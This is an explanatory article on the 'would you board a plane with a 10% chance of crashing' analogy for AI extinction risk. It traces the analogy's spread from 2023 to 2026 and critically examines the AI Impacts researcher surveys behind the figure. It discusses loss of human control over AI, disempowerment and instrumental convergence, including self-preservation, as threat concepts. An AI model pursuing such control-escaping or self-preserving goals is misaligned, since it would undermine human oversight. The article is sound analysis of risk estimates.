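# "Would you board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing?" as an analogy for AI risk

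## How the comparison was worded and how it spread

The plane analogy compares building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to boarding a plane that half its engineers give at least a 10% chance of crashing. People use it to argue that AI companies should slow down. Its best-known version opens *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a guest essay that the *New York Times* ran on 24 March 2023. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote it with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns about what technology does to society. The essay asks readers to imagine that, as they board an airplane, half the engineers behind it warn of a 10 percent chance that it will crash and kill everyone on it. It then asks whether they would still board.

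The next lines compared the plane's engineers to AI researchers. In 2022, 738 machine learning researchers answered a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading. According to Harari and colleagues, half of those surveyed put the chance that future AI systems cause "human extinction (or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment)" at 10 percent or more. Disempowerment here means, roughly, that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Harari and colleagues wrote that the companies building large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were in "a race to put all of humanity on that plane."

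### The talk and the television interview

Harris and Raskin had first presented the plane comparison to live audiences. In a 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris recalled that he and Raskin interviewed "the top 100 people in AI" in January 2023, turned what they heard into a presentation and gave it in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The recording of this talk, "The A.I. Dilemma", is dated 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released its language model GPT-4.

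Early in the talk by Harris and Raskin, Harris said that half of AI researchers put the odds of humans dying out "from our inability to control AI" at 10% or more, which he called "a stat that took me by surprise." He repeated the figure, then asked whether the audience would board a plane if half the engineers who made it gave it a 10% chance of crashing with everyone aboard. "Well we are rapidly onboarding people onto this plane," he said. The talk returned to the figure and the plane near the end, after many examples. Harris added that he did not want "five people at five companies" to put humanity aboard before anyone had worked out what future people wanted.

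The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the page for the podcast version of the talk, was published on the same day as the essay and lists the survey claim first among its "major takeaways". It also links to an interview that Harris and Raskin gave to Lester Holt of NBC. Holt told viewers that nearly half of the researchers in a recent survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and asked Raskin for his own view. Raskin said, "I don't know!", which Holt found scary. Raskin then gave the plane analogy, and Holt answered, "Leave me at the gate!"

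The exchange shows how the argument works. Raskin didn't need his own estimate of the risk, just as a passenger doesn't need to know how to inspect a wing, because the argument relies on the engineers' judgment. This makes the analogy easy to repeat, but it also means that any mistake about what AI researchers believe, or whether their expertise is comparable to that of aircraft engineers, carries over to the conclusion.

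These appearances used the same plane but compared it to different catastrophes. The talk referred only to extinction caused by a failure to control AI. The essay referred to extinction or disempowerment from future AI systems in general. On NBC, the catastrophe was an extremely bad outcome, with extinction as the example. If a group of people used an obedient AI to design a plague that killed everyone, that would fit the essay's wording but, on a natural reading, not the talk's. A world in which humans survived but had no say over anything would also fit the essay's wording and not the talk's. AI Impacts had asked separate questions about these outcomes, and the median answers were not all the same.

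"Half of researchers say 10% or more" is a claim about the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. At least half of the answers are at or above the median, but it shows little about how widely the answers vary. Five people who answer 0, 2, 10, 20 and 60 percent have a median of 10 percent, as do five people who all answer 10 percent.

Each person's answer is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly they believe something will happen. People can give such a number without past cases to count, and here they have to, because nobody has a record of earlier civilisations that built advanced AI.

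### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Half the engineers who built a plane give it at least a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone aboard.
2. You would refuse to board it.
3. AI researchers stand to advanced AI as those engineers stand to the plane, and half of them give at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment.
4. AI companies are putting everyone aboard anyway.
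5. So the companies should slow down.

Step 1 describes an imaginary plane, so it needs no defense, and few people would dispute step 2. Most of the dispute is about step 3, which combines a survey result with a comparison. Step 4 moves from personal prudence to criticism of other people's conduct. A passenger can refuse to board a plane, but people who have never used a chatbot would still be harmed in an AI catastrophe.

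Step 5 is milder than the first two steps would lead you to expect. A passenger who hears such a warning gets off the plane, but Harris told the audience that he and Raskin wanted to "selectively slow down the public deployment" of large language models. He said explicitly that they were not calling for an end to research or to building AI. He argued that airplanes are tested before they carry passengers, so the makers of AI should have to show that their systems are safe, rather than the public having to show that they are dangerous. He thought this would take a negotiated agreement, since no company could stop on its own. Raskin relayed two narrower proposals, that companies should know who gets access to a new model and that they should be liable if a model leaks and does harm.

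The essay reached much the same conclusion. "We should move at whatever speed enables us to get this right," wrote Harari and colleagues, who compared AI with new medicines that must pass safety checks before anyone sells them. They granted that AI might help defeat cancer and find answers on climate and energy, but they wanted time to update institutions. Both the essay and the talk responded to the worry that a slower West would lose to China by arguing that releasing uncontrolled AI into one's own society is the likelier way to lose.

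The talk's opening statistic is only loosely connected to the rest of the talk. It was about extinction through loss of control, but Raskin told the audience that the "AGI apocalypse" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work a human can) was a real concern but not what he and Harris had come to talk about. Most of their examples were of other harms, such as scammers who clone a voice from three seconds of audio, and a chatbot inside Snapchat that gave cheerful advice to Raskin while he posed as a 13-year-old whom an adult was grooming. Slower release would help with those, but it is much less clear what it would do about a system that escapes control inside a laboratory, especially since Harris also told the audience, "You can still do your research as fast as possible."

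### How it travelled in 2023

Some of the first press coverage left out the plane comparison. On the day the essay appeared, Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*, reported for *Fortune* that Harari wanted society to move at a speed that gets AI right, and remarked that the three writers had offered no specific ideas for regulation. Mollman mentioned neither the survey nor the boarding question. A column on the South African technology site Stuff, dated 17 April and first printed in the *Financial Mail*, included both.

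A week later, the figure was applied to an asteroid. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published in *TIME* on 25 April, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark asked readers to suppose that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction (Tegmark, 2023). He wrote that one would expect a mission to deflect it, but that half of AI researchers gave AI the same odds and the most influential responses had been denial, mockery and resignation. His version dropped the words about disempowerment and applied the whole 10% to extinction. It also lost the most uncomfortable part of the plane analogy, that the warning comes from the people who made the thing, because astronomers only observe asteroids. However, it leads more naturally to a call for collective action, since everyone is already in the asteroid's path.

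By May the claim had drawn critics. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, written for the site Warp News, Mathias Sundin (2023) complained that the claim had been spreading since Harris made it the main argument of a popular talk, and that people now repeated it as established truth at conferences and on podcasts. He objected to both the survey's response rate and the airplane comparison. As a critic, he had a reason to exaggerate how far the claim had spread, but the articles by Tegmark and in Stuff support his main point that it was spreading.

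The boarding question was used for climate change before it was used for AI risk. In September 2017 the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan and his former student Yangyang Xu published a study of high-impact warming with a probability of 5 percent or less. Monroe (2017), *New Climate Risk Classification Created to Account for Potential “Existential” Threats*, reports Ramanathan's remark that people might dismiss 5 percent as small, but it is the same as a one-in-20 chance that the plane you are about to board will crash. He said nobody would get on, "but we are willing to send our children and grandchildren on that plane."

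Ramanathan's plane has no engineers. He took the number from a study of climate projections and used the plane only to make 5 percent feel like the large risk it is. Harris and Raskin asked the plane to do that job and a second one as well, which was to vouch for the number by putting it in the mouths of the people who built the machine. (Nothing in the talk or the essay suggests that they got the idea from Ramanathan, and it is the sort of comparison that several people could easily think of separately.)

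### The return in September 2026

On 7 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted his accusation that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (getting AI systems to do what people intend), then publicly backed him. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for solving alignment for superintelligence.

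Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that there is a one-in-10 chance that "the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe", and that Boeing still does not know how to make it safe. In one respect this fits better than the 2023 wording, because the danger is in aircraft that Boeing has yet to build, and Hubinger was worried about superintelligence, not current chatbots. It also makes the question less forceful, since a passenger could reasonably stay on this flight and demand that Boeing stop work on the next generation.

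The bigger change was who supplied the number. In 2023 it had come from several hundred unnamed survey respondents. Now it came from a named person with a senior safety job at a company building the systems, which is much closer to "the engineers who built it". But it was one man's estimate, whereas the earlier figure had been attributed to half a profession. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, offered some broader support. According to Nolan, he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." That is an insider's impression, and he gave no count. Nolan also cited the 2022 survey in support, noting that its 10 percent figure for losing control of AI was close to Hubinger's. Unlike the figure in the talk and the essay, however, Hubinger's has a deadline.

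Figures of this kind are informally called p(doom), meaning a person's subjective probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Definitions of the catastrophe vary. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction, while the website If Anyone Builds It, in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, adds "similarly disastrous outcomes". Axios set Hubinger's figure next to a 25% estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things would go "really, really badly". Shendruk objects that p(doom) sounds scientific but has no data behind it. A second explainer, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), included a remark that people who offer these numbers are giving "their gut feeling". The numbers are also easy to garble. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines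 later wrote of AI destroying us by 2030.

Axios suggested that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear a safety alarm. Coxon's post in September 2026 drew over 110 million views. Jan Leike's similar warning when he left OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Nick Lichtenberg attributed much of the difference to timing, since the public had already turned against data centres by the time Coxon posted. The view counts are not evidence about the 10% estimate because, as he pointed out, a true warning and a false one can spread in the same way.

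The demands had grown too. In 2023 Harris had asked for slower public release, but not for limits on research. Now Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing a ban on superintelligence. Harris had addressed the public, but Coxon was asking researchers at the laboratories whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) used the question as the headline of a Substack newsletter post on 30 November 2026, *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* The post left out both the survey and the engineers. In it, a flight attendant announces the 10%, and the number comes from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. *If Anyone Builds It*, however, quotes Hinton as saying in 2024 that his personal estimate of the risk was "more than 50 percent."

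## What the 2022 survey asked and what it found

The 10% figure comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran by email between 12 June and 3 August 2022, largely repeating one from 2016. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team began with everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It randomly assigned them to this survey or to one run by other researchers, then looked for their email addresses. It contacted about 4,271 people and got 738 responses, a response rate of 17%.

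*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported in 2025 that 536 of the 738 respondents, or 73%, finished the survey. Nobody saw every question, because AI Impacts gave each person a random subset to keep the survey to about 15 minutes. Each result below therefore comes from fewer than 738 people, and far fewer for the questions that explicitly mention extinction.

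### Three questions about catastrophe

The impact question, which most participants answered, is about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI).

AI Impacts defined HLMI as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Participants had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

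The impact question dates from 2016 and does not define how bad "extremely bad" is. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, explained that the wording had come to seem ambiguous, so she added two questions that name the catastrophe. Both are about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The extinction question covers any way AI advances might cause this, while the control question covers only human inability to control AI. A different random group answered each question.

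| Question | What AI Impacts asked | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact question | If HLMI exists, how probable is an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" long-run effect? | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| Extinction question | How probable is it that "future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment? | 149 | 5% | Under half |
| Control question | How probable is it that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes extinction or disempowerment? | 162 | 10% | Half or more |

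AI Impacts published the 48% figure, and the other two entries in the last column follow from the medians. With 149 answers, the median is the 75th from the lowest. It was 5%, so at least 75 people answered 5% or less, and at most 74 answered 10% or more. Similarly, a median of 10% among 162 answers means that at least 81 people answered 10% or more.

None of the three questions has a deadline, so an answer of 10% could refer to a catastrophe in 2040 or in 2300. The respondents' combined forecast in 2022 gave even odds of HLMI by 2059. AI Impacts also told participants that many of the questions involved substantial uncertainties and asked for their "current best guesses".

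### Which claim fits which question

Harris's sentence in the talk fits the control question, which had a median answer of 10%. But he left out disempowerment, and we can't tell from the survey how many respondents had disempowerment in mind instead of extinction. Nolan's 2026 description of the figure as being about losing control of AI fits the same question.

The claim about "half of AI researchers" also rests on only 162 answers. Even if those respondents were a random sample of the field, a share near one half would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

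The essay by Harari and colleagues doesn't mention control, so its wording is closest to the extinction question, which had a median answer of 5%. But its 10% figure comes from the control question. Its total of over 700 respondents is for the whole survey, and only 162 people answered the control question.

AI Impacts also asked other researchers directly about the broader event, human extinction from AI, and fewer than half gave it 10% or more. This weakens an otherwise decent defense of the essay's wording. If humans go extinct because they can't control AI, they go extinct because of AI, so anyone who gives the narrower event 10% should give the broader one at least 10%. On that reading, Harari and colleagues only drew out what was implied by the answers of half the researchers asked about control.

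Holt's version on NBC was the most accurate of the three from March 2023. It matched the impact question and its 48% result almost exactly. It also reflected the answers of the most people, about 268 (48% of 559).

The weak point of Holt's version is the phrase "extremely bad", which AI Impacts illustrated with extinction but did not define. Some respondents may have included a permanent dictatorship or a war that kills a billion people. Grace thought the two newer questions counted against this worry, because their wording was much more explicit and the answers were about as high. That is fair but indirect evidence that most respondents had something close to extinction or disempowerment in mind.

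### Why the narrower question got the higher number

The chance that a plane crashes because of engine failure can't be higher than the chance that it crashes. In the same way, every future that counts towards the control question also counts towards the extinction question:

P(catastrophe through loss of control) ≤ P(catastrophe from AI)

The median answers were 10% to the control question and 5% to the extinction question. One person who gave both answers would be making a mistake.

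AI Impacts offered two explanations. One is noise. Different people answered the two questions, so the result doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. The other is the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely an event is by how well it matches a familiar picture. "Humans lose control of AI" is a story many people know, but respondents have to come up with their own story for "AI advances cause extinction."

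Grace added that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, which makes noise a more plausible explanation. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If few pick 6% or 7%, having a handful of different respondents can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

AI Impacts' larger 2023 survey supports this. Grace and colleagues found that 47% of 1,321 people gave at least 10% on the extinction question, and 51% of 661 people did on the control question. The shares differ by only four points, but they fall on either side of half, so the first median is 5% and the second is 10%. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. The heuristic may have had some effect, but the gap can be explained without it.

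Two people arguing about the plane analogy may be describing almost the same spread of answers even when they seem to disagree by a factor of two. For example, a critic may object that the median was really 5%, while a campaigner says that half of researchers gave at least 10%.

### What the analogy leaves out

The impact question also produced numbers for good outcomes, and these were higher than the numbers for bad ones.

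| Long-run effect of HLMI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 24% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 14% |

On average, respondents assigned a 50% probability to good outcomes and 31% to bad ones. They thought an extremely good outcome was considerably more likely than an extremely bad one. The plane analogy leaves out extremely good outcomes, because the best outcome for a passenger is arriving at the destination.

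Respondents disagreed widely about the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. A quarter of them put it at 0%, 48% put it at 10% or more, and only about 27% were in between. The mean of 14% is well above the median because some people gave very high numbers. In a faithful version of the analogy, nearly half the engineers would say the plane had at least a 10% chance of crashing, and a quarter would say it had no chance of crashing.

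In the 2022 survey, 11% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks were almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research, and another 48% said this was true to a large extent. But 69% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Perhaps many respondents thought that AI did pose risks, but that the public was worried about the wrong things.

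### Where the figure stands now

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, after ChatGPT's release and after the plane analogy had spread. It invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, and got 2,778 respondents. On the impact question, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The median stayed at 5%. The wider range of venues probably doesn't explain the drop, since Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample.

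The 2023 survey also included a version of the extinction question with a deadline of 100 years, and 41% of the 655 people who answered it gave a probability of at least 10%. The figures for the versions without a deadline were 47% and 51%. Across all four questions the range was 38% to 51%, so "half of researchers" is at the top of the range. The 2023 respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2047, 13 years sooner than the 2022 respondents had. Oddly, fewer of them gave a high probability to an extremely bad result.

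AI Impacts has since published results from a survey in 2024. The headline of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This suggests that expected dates moved closer again, but the headline doesn't give a probability of extinction.

Other groups have given much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question was not limited to AI, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, a distinction that Harris's sentence left out. The attendees had chosen to work on the danger, so their median can't serve as an updated figure for machine learning researchers in general.

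The audience at a public event at Harvard University was even more pessimistic. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer to an adapted extinction question before the event was between 40% and 60%. The mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers who answered the original question in 2023.

The plane analogy is meant to persuade people that AI development should slow down, but researchers were split on this in 2023. AI Impacts asked them what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress, 39% faster progress, and 27% the current speed. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of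 frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Some of the difference between the surveys may come from who answered and how the question was put.

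## Whether the survey can speak for AI researchers

Of the 162 people who answered the control question in 2022, 81 gave a chance of 10% or more. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell cited that number in a blog post fact-checking the claim about half of AI researchers. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt repeated the count in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* and called it "quite a stretch" to generalize from 81 people, some of them students, to half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members.

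### Few people answered

Sundin divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people AI Impacts had contacted and called the result a response rate of 4 percent. The division is right (it gives 3.8%), but it combines two different things:

162/4,271 = 738/4,271 × 162/738 ≈ 17% × 22%

The 17% is the share of people who answered the email. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that the 22% is mostly the result of assigning questions at random. Most of the other 576 people didn't answer the control question because they were never shown it. By Sundin's method, AI Impacts could have quadrupled the "response rate" by asking fewer questions.

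But Grace's reply fits the 2023 survey better than the 2022 one. In 2023, 95% of those who started the survey finished it, compared with only 73% in 2022. Some of the 202 people who left the 2022 survey early would presumably have received the control question if they had stayed. Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of those who saw any given question answered it. After adjusting for people who left early and people who skipped the question, a fair response rate for the control question is about 11% to 13%, which is three times Sundin's figure but still lower than 17%.

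If everyone who left early would have answered below 10%, the share answering 10% or more would fall from 50% to about 36%. That assumption is deliberately harsh, and the 2023 survey is good evidence against it, because hardly anyone left early and 51% of the 661 people who answered the same question still gave at least 10%.

The small number of answers matters less than "81 people" makes it sound. For a share near one half, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

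√(0.5 × 0.5 / 162) ≈ 0.039

or about 4 percentage points. Doubling it gives the 8-point margin of error, so a 95% interval runs from 42% to 58%. The size of the field hardly affects this. A random sample of 162 is about as precise for 500,000 researchers as for 10,000, so Weiss-Blatt's comparison of 81 people with hundreds of thousands isn't a strong objection by itself.

However, the formula assumes a random sample. A random subset of the 738 respondents saw the control question, but all 738 had chosen to take part in the survey.

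### Worried researchers may have answered more often

Non-response bias occurs when people who answer a survey have different views from those who don't. Suppose that only a quarter of researchers would give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but that 34% of them answer the survey, compared with 11% of everyone else. The overall response rate would be 17%, as in 2022, and half the respondents would give at least 10%. Surveying more people would give the same misleading result if the two groups' response rates stayed the same. If the true share were 40%, response rates of 21% and 14% would be enough to make it appear to be half.

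The Harvard audience whose median was around 50% shows how much a self-selected group's answers can differ from a broader group's, but self-selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also mentions that the audience chose from ranges instead of typing a number, that the question had changed slightly, and that AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers answered.

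The team behind the 2022 survey had little evidence at first on whether the respondents were representative of AI researchers. In an August 2022 discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), Zach Stein-Perlman, who helped analyse the answers, said he didn't think they had data on selection bias and couldn't think of a good way to measure it.

Grace has since argued that the bias is small. Views about extinction can't affect who responds if people don't know the survey will ask about it, and the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire opened in much the same way. Some people might still have recognised the organisers. But in 2022 Grace had tried different logos on the invitations to raise the response rate, including those of two institutes known for studying extinction risk. The choice of logo seemed to make little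 difference, with 8% to 9% of people responding to each combination before reminders. She concedes that this was not a careful experiment.

She also argues that if researchers who dismiss the risk disliked such questions, many would have quit on reaching them, and in 2023 very few did. But this evidence covers only people who had begun to answer. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they could see the pages up to the third, which mentions human extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

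There is little evidence on how many others declined for that kind of reason. In 2024 Grace invited people who didn't want to take the survey to say why. Only 12 replied, and two of them mentioned consequences they feared from such research. She considers 10% a high guess for the share of non-respondents who stay away because of their opinions, and says that even this would change the results little. In the 2022 survey, 10% of non-respondents would be about 8% of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered below 10%, and the other non-respondents were like the respondents, the true share answering 10% or more would be 46%. Grace is right that this change is small, but the claim that half of researchers answered 10% or more would then be false.

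Her best evidence comes from respondents who had barely considered the subject. The 2023 survey asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who had thought so little about the topic probably didn't spend a quarter of an hour on the survey because they cared about it.

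At the other end, 10.3% said the subject had particularly interested them. Even if all of them had answered at least 10% on the control question, removing them would only lower the 2023 share giving that answer from 51% to about 45%.

Grace's subgroup result is good evidence for the 5% median she is defending. But the plane analogy's claim about half of researchers requires a median of 10%. A group with a median of 5% might have 49% of its members at 10% or above, or none, so her result doesn't support that claim. It also doesn't show the views of people who skipped the survey because they found the whole subject silly.

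Some differences in participation would lower the survey's risk estimates rather than raise them. In 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably overrepresented and that non-response bias is hard to eliminate. She suggests paying some people much more than the usual $50 and checking whether their answers differ. This would be a good test for non-response bias because it would bring in people who normally ignore the invitation.

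The evidence makes it unlikely that a small, worried minority produced the result. The claim that half of researchers gave at least 10% is much less secure, because the share was so close to 50% that even a slight bias toward worried respondents would mean the true share was below half. "More than a third" would be safer, and the plane analogy would still be frightening with that figure.

### Who was invited, and who paid

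Many papers at machine learning conferences have students among their authors. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her own invitation to the 2023 survey and suspected that the survey attracted junior people because they have fewer emails. She also objected that the survey covered more venues in 2023 but still left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

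Grace and colleagues can answer the objection about junior people, because in 2023 seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. The omission of ethics conferences is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows how the people who publish there would have answered. Critics of the survey told Scientific American that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination, privacy and labor rights, subjects that ethics researchers study. Including more of these researchers might well have lowered the estimates. The respondents are best described as people who publish at leading machine learning venues, a narrower group than "AI researchers".

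Weiss-Blatt objected more bluntly to the funding. She listed AI Impacts backers that have an interest in extinction risk, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and quoted Grace's view that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity". She compared the team's work on AI safety to research on vaccine safety by Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. She adds that it would be strange to spend $100,000 paying respondents in order to reduce bias, only to reintroduce it to please funders. The first reply leaves out part of the worry, because researchers who already share their funders' concerns can write questions that reflect them without any pressure.

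Still, the answers came from the researchers surveyed, not the funders, and AI Impacts published the questions and the anonymised data, which Weiss-Blatt used for her own analysis. She also thought it was no coincidence that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey, but the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in October 2025.

Dietterich criticized the questions themselves, pointing out that some assumed high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher accepts. That is a fair criticism of the impact question, but the control question contained no such assumption. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who regretted taking part, objected that the survey gave no mechanism for extinction. His objection applies to all the questions about catastrophe, because respondents had to imagine a mechanism for themselves.

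Other teams have found concern among researchers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors by Baobao Zhang and colleagues. About 20% of those invited took part, and the median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the 2022 survey. The two surveys defined high-level machine intelligence differently, so the gap may not reflect a difference in opinion. In a separate 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

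### Percentages and odds

A more troubling objection is that people may give a completely different number if the question's format changes. In a survey that Ezra Karger and colleagues published in 2023, college graduates gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten example probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X".

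| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The answers for extinction from any cause differ by a factor of 750,000. If AI researchers were equally sensitive to the format, that would seriously weaken the plane analogy, because almost anyone would board a plane with a 1-in-30-million chance of crashing.

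But the follow-up both changed the format and showed people a list that included some extremely small probabilities, so either change could have caused the drop. The lower numbers also aren't obviously more sensible. Taken literally, the typical respondent thought AI was a third as likely to wipe out humanity this century as a particular baby was to become president. It seems more likely that many respondents had no settled number in mind and were influenced by how the question was presented.

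Grace argues that this is unlikely to have affected AI researchers much. A person who believes the chance is one in a million, but thinks they must enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or far more, and it is unlikely that all of them were trying to express tiny probabilities. She knew of no other study that had found such an effect. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave answers that were similar to the others' or somewhat higher.

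Her point about whole numbers is a good answer to the idea that people were rounding, but a weaker one to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers a question brings to mind. Someone who has never considered the matter may feel that 5 or 10 is a modest reply when asked for a percentage. AI Impacts varied the wording of its questions about catastrophe and got similar answers, but every version asked for a percentage.

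Question format also affected respondents' answers elsewhere in the survey. In 2023, half of them estimated the chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by certain years, and the other half estimated when that chance would reach certain levels. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. A factor of two is tiny compared with 750,000, but it is the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of crashing. The survey is decent evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that they put the risk at 10%.

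### Whether they are the right experts

An aircraft engineer knows how planes fail, but Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting, who may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect where AI goes. Dietterich doubted that most of them were "performing a careful risk analysis". Some people also doubt that the answers reflect what researchers believe. *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* points out that researchers' public behavior seems inconsistent with half of them believing there is a 10% chance that their work ends in catastrophe. One reply was that the numbers may not be all-things-considered beliefs.

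*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people in AI, mostly academics, and tested what they knew about the arguments for danger. Instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, is central to the case that people could lose control of AI. Yet 63% of the respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The same was true of a third of respondents for the "AI alignment problem" and of none for machine learning algorithms.

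Researchers' fears do not seem to come from a lack of knowledge, since Field found that the people who knew least about AI safety ideas were the least worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Overall, 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

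Field suggests that some of the skepticism comes from not knowing the research. The reverse is also possible, since people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. Participants' views barely changed after Field gave them a short text to read, which for some contained arguments about AI risk. The correlations are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. Field's survey had a response rate of about 10%, and most of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship program, so it has the same selection problem as the survey it might help to explain.

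Longer discussion doesn't seem to settle disagreements about the risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists debate superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. After four months, and with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had changed the other's views much.

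Fisher and Severini (2025) offer a possible explanation for this stalemate in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society rest largely on assumptions about history and how technology develops, which technical training doesn't settle. They also want to broaden who counts as an expert. They mention that Hinton, whose estimates now circulate with the plane question, partly attributed his worry to being "mildly depressed".

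The estimate depends heavily on which experts are asked. Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 that the median probability given for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. These figures exclude disempowerment and anything after 2100, so they should be lower than the answers AI Impacts got. But all three groups answered the same question, and the highest median was more than twelve times the lowest.

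## Whether building AI is like boarding a plane

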